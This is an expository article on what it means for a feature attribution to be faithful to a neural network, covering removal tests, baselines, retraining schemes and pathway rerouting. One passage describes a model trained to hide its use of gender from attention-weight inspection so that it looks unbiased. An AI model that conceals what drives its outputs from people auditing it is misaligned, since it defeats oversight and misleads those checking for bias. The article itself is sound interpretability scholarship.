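# External and internal faithfulness: what it means for a feature attribution to be faithful to a neural network

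## What does it mean to ask whether a feature attribution is faithful?

A feature attribution is a list of scores that explains one output of a neural network. Each score measures how much one feature of the input mattered to that output. A feature may be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a film review or a column in a loan application. An attribution is faithful if it is true of the network it explains. Researchers roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about what the scores must match. Some want the scores to describe how the output responds when features are removed, while others want them to reflect the computation that produced the output.

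*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives some practical reasons to care whether an attribution is faithful. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to trace a wrong prediction to a feature that the network should have ignored. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must give the applicant the principal reasons. If a network made the decision, an attribution is one way to find those reasons. If the attribution is unfaithful, the developer fixes the wrong thing, and the applicant is given a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

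### Features, layers and baselines

A network is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of d numbers, into an output. It does so in layers. The first layer turns the input into a new list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last layer produces the output:

h₁ = g₁(x), h₂ = g₂(h₁), …, f(x) = g_L(h_{L−1})

Each number in an intermediate list h is the activation of one unit. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step, called ReLU, matters below because it makes parts of f flat.

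A classifier outputs one score per class, and an attribution explains just one of these scores. If the network labels a photograph "fireboat", then f(x) denotes the fireboat score. It still denotes the fireboat score after someone alters the photograph, even if the network then gives it a different label. The attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). In most methods, a positive φᵢ means that feature i raised the score, and a negative φᵢ means that the feature lowered it.

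The obvious way to test whether a feature mattered is to remove it and see how the output changes. An ordinary network needs a number in every input slot, so researchers replace the feature with a stand-in value, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend this by analogy with everyday blame, where people blame an event on a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. They recommend a baseline on which the network's output is close to zero. For object recognition that is usually a black image, and for text it can be a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode a word.

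Black is only one possible replacement for a removed pixel. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some insert zeros, some blur the region, some average the output over values drawn from a dataset, and some use a generative model to fill in likely values. The choice affects the attribution, because replacing an already black pixel with black changes nothing, even if the network depends heavily on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe using a zero baseline as mixing up "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

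With a baseline fixed, the simplest attribution is the leave-one-out score:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

Here "x without feature i" means the input with feature i set to its baseline value and every other feature unchanged. If the fireboat score is 0.9 and drops to 0.6 when the baseline covers the water jets, the jets get an attribution of 0.3. Removing a single pixel rarely changes an image network's output much, so researchers slide a patch across the image and score each region it covers.

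### Other ways to compute the scores

Gradient methods use the slope of the output at the input:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The slope measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all features. Slopes are misleading where f has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

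Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues devised to avoid this failure, accumulate the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

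Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about sharing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature at its baseline, restore the features one by one in a random order, and note how much the output moves when feature i comes back. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are absent. These scores also add up to the total change from the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SHAP, which replaces the single baseline with an average over possible values. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy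 three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more. The exact calculation needs 2^d values of v for d features, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so software estimates the scores by sampling.

Two other families of methods are common. Backward credit-passing methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, start with the output score and divide it among the units of the layer below, repeating this layer by layer until the whole score is assigned to the input features. Optimised-mask methods adjust a mask over the input until they find a small region whose removal sharply lowers the output score, or one that preserves the score on its own.

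Two small functions are enough to show that these rules conflict. One is the product x₁x₂, which is Sarpong and Commey's running example, and the other is the minimum, which comes from Sundararajan and colleagues.

| Function and input | Baseline | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
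| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

With the baseline at (0, 0), leave-one-out gives each factor of the product a full point, because setting either one to 0 makes the product 0, although there is only one point to share. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), x₁ gets no credit under any rule except the gradient, which doesn't use a baseline, even though the function and the input haven't changed. For the minimum, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line and so sets the output by itself, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

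That table contains no arithmetic errors. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method compares the input with something different. The methods also disagree on large networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A clinician who runs two methods may well get two rather different lists. Although each list is right about its own comparison, the clinician wanted to know about the network.

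### Convincing is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other, so the more sensible-looking of two lists isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

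Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes shows how the model reached it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The judge would have less reason to hesitate than if the explanation looked odd, and could make a legal decision based on factors the model didn't use.

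Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme examples of how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A complete copy of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no audience would find it an explanation. If we asked people which features they would have relied on and presented their answers as the network's, the result would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the network. The paper also describes an experiment on attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how much each word feeds into a language model's next step, which many people treat as importance scores. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to keep its attention weights low on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions, so someone who checked those weights could easily have passed the model as unbiased.

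Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Suppose an attribution for a film review puts its highest scores on "the" and "a". The attribution may be wrong, or the network may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. Lyu and colleagues use this case to show that an implausible explanation may or may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human-labelled "correct" features as a standard, because an attribution has to explain the network's mistakes as well as its successes, and the labels record only how a person would have decided.

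Measuring whether explanations make users better at a task doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The system is useful even though its highlights don't explain how the model made its predictions.

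Jacovi and Goldberg also accept imperfect explanations. Any explanation simpler than the network discards information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. Instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, they prefer a graded measure that lets users judge when an explanation is faithful enough for the job.

### Two senses of the word

Even when separated from plausibility, faithfulness is hard to define. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's "reasoning process", then ask what such a process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found no consistent formal definition in the literature as of 2020. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that most work still defines the faithfulness of attributions informally or through particular tests, and offers its own definition. Shanklin and colleagues call the faithfulness requirement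 incompletely specified.

Shanklin and colleagues also word their definition differently from Jacovi and Goldberg. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process. Behaviour is which outputs the network gives for which inputs, while the reasoning process, if the network has one, happens in the layers between them.

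Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, call the two ideas "overall" faithfulness and internal faithfulness. They measure overall faithfulness by masking parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Internal faithfulness concerns the hidden layers. Because overall faithfulness involves only the network's inputs and outputs, external faithfulness is a clearer name for it.

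An attribution is externally faithful if removing or keeping the features it names changes the output as its scores indicate. For example, replacing the highest-scoring pixels with the baseline should lower the class score steeply, while replacing the lowest-scoring pixels should barely change it. Checking this requires only running the network on altered inputs, without access to its internals. Researchers have built numerical tests on this idea, such as insertion and deletion, which add or remove features in order of their scores. The result is always relative to a baseline, as the table above illustrates.

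An explanation is internally faithful if it reflects the computation inside the network that produced the output. Zhang and McMillan point out that every activation in a network can be read, and that the difficulty is having millions or billions of them. They argue that a measure of faithfulness should cover the intermediate layers, because any reasoning the model does takes place there. For the masks they study, this means that hiding irrelevant parts of an image should remove the corresponding features from the hidden layers without creating new ones. Otherwise a mask could keep the class score high by activating feature detectors unrelated to the original image. It is less clear how to apply this idea to attributions in general, because a list of input scores has no entries for hidden units.

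Lyu and colleagues and Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, both illustrate the difference with sorting programs. One program swaps neighbours that are out of order until none are left. Another cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both return the same sorted list for any input, so a description of the swapping program correctly predicts every output of the merging program but is wrong about how it gets there.

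Other work draws much the same distinction using different terms. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) keeps both terms and defines explanatory faithfulness layer by layer. Olah uses the term mechanistic faithfulness when discussing transcoders, which are sparse, more readable substitutes for parts of a network. A transcoder may reproduce a layer's results by a different mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) divides whole research programmes in the same way, into behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability, which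 examines its activations and weights.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses the term "internal faithfulness" differently, to describe surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a network. A surrogate is internally faithful in this sense if the justifications for its predictions match the network's. A typical check compares the top-scoring features in the two models' attributions. Because this check takes the attributions as given, it cannot establish whether they reflect what happens inside either model.

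## What do removal tests measure, and do they agree?

External faithfulness is a claim about how a network's output changes when features are removed. A leave-one-out score checks that claim for one feature at a time, but an attribution scores every feature, so researchers have devised tests that evaluate all the scores together. The formulas below reuse v(S) from the definition of Shapley values, which is the output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest are set to the baseline. N is the set of all features, so v(N) = f(x), and S_k is the set of the k highest-scoring features.

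### Five tests and their formulas

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two of the tests, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they did not want to use human labels as the standard. If a network relied on the road beneath a car, an attribution that correctly highlighted the road would score poorly against a box that a person drew around the car.

For deletion, a program blacks out the pixels in batches, highest scores first, and runs the network after each batch. The loop in the supplementary material for *RISE* stops when no non-zero pixels remain. The result is the area under the curve of the class score, here written for batches of one feature:

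Deletion = (1/d) × Σₖ ½ [ v(N∖S_{k−1}) + v(N∖S_k) ], for k = 1, …, d

A small area means that the score collapsed early, which supports the claim that the network needed the top-ranked pixels. Insertion runs in the other direction. It starts from an image with everything removed and restores the pixels, highest scores first:

Insertion = (1/d) × Σₖ ½ [ v(S_{k−1}) + v(S_k) ], for k = 1, …, d

A large area under the insertion curve is good, because it means a few top-ranked pixels were enough to bring the class score back. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which also optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

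DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, proposed a pair of tests for explanations that pick out a set of words S:

Comprehensiveness(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

Sufficiency(S) = v(N) − v(S)

High comprehensiveness means that removing the chosen words lowers the output, so the output depended on them. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score is the good one. It means that the chosen words alone produce nearly the same output. When S contains one feature, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score. To grade a full attribution, researchers compute these scores for the top few per cent of words and average them over several cut-offs.

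DeYoung and colleagues called the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question" and offered their two tests as a start. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both because a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues found that they give better scores to more faithful explanations and require little computation. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that comparison counted how often each metric scored a faithful explanation better than a random one. This is a fairly weak check, because a test can tell a serious attribution from noise and still rank two serious attributions in the wrong order.

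Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws a random perturbation I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the drop that the attribution predicts, φ·I, with the drop that occurs:

Infidelity = E_I [ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

An infidelity of zero is a perfect score, but only for the perturbations the evaluator chose. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists completeness tests as a complement to infidelity. When features are either 0 or 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness is the same check as infidelity with a single perturbation that removes every feature.

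### The tests disagree about a function of three features

Suppose a lender's network gives an application 0.6 points if the applicant has a salary or a guarantor, and 0.4 points for a clean repayment record:

f = 0.6 × OR(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

An applicant has all three, so x = (1, 1, 1) and f(x) = 1. The baseline is 0 for every feature. One explanation attributes the output to the salary, x₁, and another attributes it to the repayment record, x₃.

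| Selection | Output if only this is kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output if this is removed | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The salary scores higher on sufficiency because the salary alone produces a higher model output than the repayment record alone. The repayment record scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the salary doesn't change the output as long as the guarantor remains.

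Insertion and deletion disagree in the same way. If the attribution ranks the features x₁, x₃, x₂, both areas are 0.70. If it ranks them x₃, x₁, x₂, the insertion area is 0.63 and the deletion area is 0.57. So the ranking that starts with the salary is better on insertion and worse on deletion. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives 0 for the salary-first ranking and 0.07 for the other, which favours putting the repayment record first. This result is fragile, because changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 makes the combined score favour the salary-first ranking, even though insertion and deletion each still prefer the same ranking as before.

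Infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on the perturbations used. If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, the output drops by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have an infidelity of 0.06. If the only perturbation removes all three features, the Shapley values have an infidelity of zero and (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0.36.

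Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some network and input, the tests rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that this is true of every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their proof compares three attributions for a function of four features. Infidelity removes single features in this proof, while the other two tests use each attribution's top two features.

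| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one test. This happens even though restoring a feature never lowers the function's output. Shanklin and colleagues also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for image attributions and found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

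### One unfinished requirement, or several rival ones?

Shanklin and colleagues go on to ask what kind of disagreement this is. They write each test as a "faithfulness functional" with three parts:

Faith(e) = A_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here e is the explanation. The comparisons ω are altered inputs, drawn from the distribution ν, to compare with the original. The assessment ℓ scores the network's response to each comparison, and the aggregation A combines the scores into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form while preserving how each test ranks explanations, and they show that deletion also fits the form. The table below covers the five tests above and faithfulness correlation.

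| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the grades combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the chosen features | A large drop in the output | One comparison |
| Deletion | The input without the top k features, for each k | A low remaining output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The chosen features alone | A high remaining output | One comparison |
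| Insertion | The top k features alone, for each k | A high output | Mean |
| Infidelity | The input minus a random perturbation | A small squared error in the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input without a random set of fixed size | Drops that grow with the summed scores of the removed features | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the disagreement. Each test's formula defines its own quantity exactly, which rules out one of them, that the tests are imperfect measures of a single quantity. In the loan example, no amount of extra sampling would make the two rankings agree.

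Shanklin and colleagues argue that every test applies the same standard, which is whether the explanation's claim about the model is correct. They therefore also reject the view that the tests express rival ideas of faithfulness. The tests differ in the claim they check. For example, the explanation "the salary" can mean that the approval depended on the salary, which is false, or that the salary alone supplies most of the score, which is true. A set of features or a list of scores doesn't specify which claim is meant.

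They defend the remaining answer, that faithfulness is one relation between explanation and model. The general requirement specifies that relation only in part, and how the explanation is used has to determine the rest. They work through the example of credit-denial notices, where this seems right because no disagreement remains once someone decides what the explanation is supposed to claim.

The argument applies only to external faithfulness. To qualify for the functional, the only information a test may use about the model is its output scores on the original and altered inputs. A given attribution therefore gets the same grade for any two networks with identical outputs, even if their hidden layers work differently. As an example of a rival idea, Shanklin and colleagues mention an account on which the model's internal computation must run through the explanation. None of their eight tests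 is of that kind, and their entry condition would exclude it, so the shared standard they find partly reflects which tests they admitted. They limit their conclusion to the methods in their scope, and within that scope they have a good theory of external faithfulness. The functional cannot be used to decide whether internal faithfulness is another way to complete the same idea or a competitor to it.

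### A masked input is still an input

All of these formulas rely on v(S), in which a baseline replaces the absent features. As *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out, every output therefore depends jointly on the features the mask kept and the values it inserted. Such mixtures may not have appeared in the training data. If the output drops, the missing feature may have mattered, or the network may just be responding to an unfamiliar input.

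Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A network correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour in full view, the label flips to "healthy". The errors lean towards "healthy" across many scans, even when the masks avoid the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. Researchers call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on original inputs:

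Bias = D_KL( class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on original inputs )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. In the tumour case, a deletion test would count the blacked-out background as supporting the diagnosis.

Petsiuk and colleagues anticipated this hazard. If insertion restores an oval patch of pixels to a plain grey canvas, the network may classify the image as a balloon with high confidence. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which leaves no sharp edges around the restored patch. For deletion they use a constant fill, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The insertion and deletion halves of the standard test therefore define a missing pixel differently.

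In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a standard image classifier and more than 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They also prove that this problem exists even for linear models. Suppose a linear model has slopes of 1 and 3, and its input values are 10 and 1. Setting each feature to zero moves the output by 10 and 3, so the first feature matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature moves the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more. In general, integrated gradients are optimal for deletion with a zero baseline, and plain gradients are optimal with added noise.

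Insertion rankings barely changed when Picard and colleagues varied the baseline, but the reason is not reassuring. On average, 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from anything in the training data. The test starts from an image made entirely of filler and favors whichever attribution soonest makes it resemble the training data. Deletion rankings are unstable, but most of the deletion score comes from fairly natural images.

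*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* argues that choosing the baseline that gives the best faithfulness scores is circular, because an attribution scores higher when it uses the same baseline as the test.

### Filling the gap with something realistic

Replacing a deleted feature with something plausible, such as background painted in by a generative model, is meant to avoid strange inputs, but it can make a correct attribution fail the test. Picard and colleagues show this with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an attribution correctly names the snow, the test deletes the snow first. The generative model then fills the gap based on the rest of the picture, which leads it to paint in more snow. The network's score stays high because there is still snow in the image, so the attribution fails.

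The difficulty is more serious with correlated columns in a table, because it can hide discrimination. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) imagine a credit model that has learnt to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score, in a dataset where most of that group have low incomes. A simple imitation that uses only income may predict the model's scores well, and an explanation based on that imitation will make the model look unbiased. They note that sampling realistic inputs makes the problem worse. High-income applicants from that group are rare, so few samples would reveal the difference between the model and its imitation.

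The formula for realistic removal points to the same trouble. As Sarpong and Commey set it out, the output with only the features in S present becomes an average over likely completions:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose f uses ethnicity and ignores income. Knowing an applicant's income still changes the likely ethnicity, and therefore changes v. A Shapley value computed from this v will assign credit to income, which did not affect the decision. Replacing the absent features without regard to the ones that remain avoids this error, but it brings back the implausible inputs. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Realistic removal also requires estimating how every feature depends on all the others.

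Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual baselines, those that remove more information produce less natural images. They propose searching for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, reasoning that such an image is blank to that particular network. This baseline balanced information removal and naturalness better than the fills they compared it with. However, it requires access to the hidden layers, so an external test that uses it depends on the network's internals to define what counts as removed.

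Transformers process an image as a set of patches, which allows a more literal kind of removal than filling in pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, compares several fills with attention masking, which suppresses the chosen patches inside the network's attention computation. The paper's "black" and "white" fills lie outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so they are extreme examples of unnatural input. Attention masking inserts no fake pixels, but training may not have prepared the network for missing patches.

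### Retraining the network

Another approach keeps the unnatural inputs but retrains the network on them. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They deleted the top-scoring features from every example in a dataset, trained a new network on the result, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on inputs with features missing, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. By this measure, many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores.

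Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result on three small image datasets and argue that the test is at fault, partly because of how it treats negative attribution scores. A feature can support the correct class but support other classes more. A classifier usually converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature that raises the score for "kite" a little and the scores for other birds a lot will lower the probability of "kite". An accurate attribution can therefore give that feature a negative score. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, which leaves these features in place, and the new network learns to recognise the class from them.

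Their alternative is to keep the top-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain. In one example with 90% of the features removed, this gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR, although the altered images looked similar. They also propose faster versions that fine-tune the existing network instead of training a new one. The fastest freezes the hidden layers and adjusts only the final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

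A more basic worry than speed is that retraining measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the attribution was supposed to explain. Suppose that in the lender's data, applicants have a guarantor exactly when they have a salary. The original network uses only the salary, and the attribution correctly shows this. ROAR deletes the salary column and trains a new network, which learns to use the guarantor column and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Cai and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model has learned and what the data contain.

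Keeping only the attributed features and retraining lets the correct attribution pass, since the salary column alone preserves accuracy. But an attribution that named the guarantor, which the original network ignored, would also pass, because the new network could learn from that column just as easily. Freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the final layer makes this wrong attribution fail, because if the hidden layers ignore the guarantor, the new final layer cannot learn from that column. However, the new final layer may still use something that the hidden layers extracted but the original output never used.

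A fully retrained network is a different model from the one being explained, so its accuracy is mainly evidence about the information in the dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their functional because it intervenes on the model, while their tests hold the model fixed. ROAR also evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, so it could not show whether the reasons in one rejected applicant's letter were true.

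The evidence that the newer versions are sound is also rather circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat plain gradients on theoretical grounds, and they count this result as support for their tests. On a transformer called SwinT, however, integrated gradients did hardly better than random. The gap in their accuracy measure between keeping and removing the top features was 3.31, compared with 21.50 on the older ResNet50. Here they blame the attribution method and suggest possible causes, such as opposing effects that cancel along the line from baseline to input. They may well be right, but with no known correct attribution to check against, a surprising score could equally come from a flaw in the test.

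Sridhar and colleagues retrain even less. They freeze the whole network and fit a linear correction to its output scores z, replacing z with Wz + b, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. For m classes, the correction has only m² + m parameters, and fitting it requires no access to the network's internals. In their medical benchmarks, it reduced missingness bias about as well as methods that need far more computation, and sometimes better. However, it is fitted to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour and the score should drop. Because it has few parameters and takes only the scores as input, not the image, it should mostly remove the average bias towards "healthy". Any attribution computed with the correction explains the corrected network, not the original.

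### Training on masked inputs from the beginning

If the deployed network has learnt from the start to handle missing features, there is no question about which model is being explained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes this approach with a language model called Steerling-8B. Training replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, with a mask token, and the network learns to reconstruct the hidden words. A removal test can then mask words and still give the network the kind of input it was trained on, so the test can use the deployed network itself.

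The paper defines faithfulness by two conditions, relative to a chosen family of interventions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

| observed change − predicted change | ≤ ξ

Agreement is similar to infidelity, but it limits the worst error instead of averaging the errors. Validity requires the network's training to have covered the altered inputs. This is the useful addition because it rules out scores based on outputs for kinds of input the network wasn't trained on. Deletion with black pixels is therefore invalid for any network that wasn't trained on images with black patches, however good the score.

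Masking has to be built into training by whoever makes the model. An auditor who receives a finished network, or can only query one over the internet, cannot change how it was trained. Steerling-8B, which was trained with masking, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance, because the models differ in many other ways.

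A small drop is still ambiguous even when the network was trained with masks. A network trained to reconstruct hidden words predicts them well. If the context makes a word easy to predict, masking it will barely change the output, even if the network relied on that word when it was visible. In effect, the network does its own realistic infilling, and the score measures what the word adds to its context.

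Agreement also holds only for the interventions tested. In the loan example, the scores (0, 0, 0.4) perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they predict no change when salary and guarantor are both removed, and the output actually falls by 0.6. Testing pairs as well would expose the error but require many more runs. No set of input changes, however large, would reveal how the network combined the features to produce its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has a separate condition for that, called nativeness, which requires the attributed variables to be part of the computation that produces the output. The paper includes nativeness in its definition of an inherently interpretable model, but not in its definition of faithfulness.

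## Can an explanation control the output while bypassing the original computation?

A masked image can produce the right output without following the original pathway, which is the sequence of internal units and representations that carried the output on the clean (unaltered) image. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. A test that records only outputs still gives full credit to the attribution that supplied the mask. In the latest version of their paper, retitled *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (November 2026), they produced the effect deliberately by building attributions that directly optimised the insertion score, then looked inside the networks to see where the high scores came from.

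### An attribution built to win the insertion test

Zhang and McMillan call their optimiser Ensemble Quantile Optimization, or EQO. It takes one photograph and a trained classifier, whose weights it leaves alone, and learns soft masks for the photograph. A soft mask gives each pixel a number m between 0 and 1, and the network receives a blend:

masked pixel = m × original pixel + (1 − m) × filler

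Insertion scores a whole curve, so EQO learns five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It starts with the smallest and takes 100 gradient steps to raise the class score, while a penalty keeps the mask near its target area. Each later mask can only add to what the previous one revealed, so the pixels in the smallest mask rank highest. During training, the filler that replaces hidden pixels is a solid colour that changes at random on every step, so that the masks don't become tailored to one background. The insertion test uses a fixed filler.

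The main experiment used 3,000 photographs per network from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. EQO reached an insertion area of 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50. Grad-CAM, a popular method that marks the regions where a late convolutional layer supports the class, reached 0.453 and 0.563. The best of the eleven existing methods compared reached 0.487 and 0.566. Judged by insertion alone, EQO's maps would be the most faithful by a wide margin.

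### Switching off the channels behind the original prediction

Zhang and McMillan then checked whether the network relied on the same channels for the masked images as for the original photograph. A channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. The block they tested has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50.

For each photograph, a program first finds the channels that support the clean prediction. It tries setting each channel to zero, keeps off the one whose loss lowers the class probability most, and repeats the search among the rest. It stops when the probability has fallen to half its original value. The program then runs the insertion test again with those channels still off, and compares the two areas:

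ρ = insertion area with the channels off ÷ insertion area with the network intact

Suppose an attribution has an insertion area of 0.45 on the intact network and 0.18 with the channels off. Then ρ = 0.18 ÷ 0.45 = 0.40, so 40% of the score remains. If another attribution's area falls from 0.73 to 0.58, its ρ is 0.79. The network still assigns most of that attribution's masked images to the right class without the channels on which the original prediction depended.

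The real figures are close to these invented ones. EQO's average ρ was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Every other method in the main comparison scored between 0.357 and 0.424 on VGG16 and between 0.382 and 0.458 on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left the scores almost unchanged, with a ρ of about 0.995, so the drop comes from which channels are off, not how many.

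Part of EQO's high ρ could come from overshoot. EQO maximises the raw class score, but the insertion area uses probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a masked image with a far higher class score than necessary can lose some support and keep a probability near 1. Another possible reason is that the search for channels stops at half the original probability, which leaves other channels from the original pathway in place. But when the search continued until only a quarter of the probability remained, EQO's ρ on VGG16 was still 0.726, while the other methods in that test fell to between 0.209 and 0.279. Results at two earlier layers were similar. Overshoot remains a possible explanation, although overshoot through other channels is arguably a kind of rerouting too.

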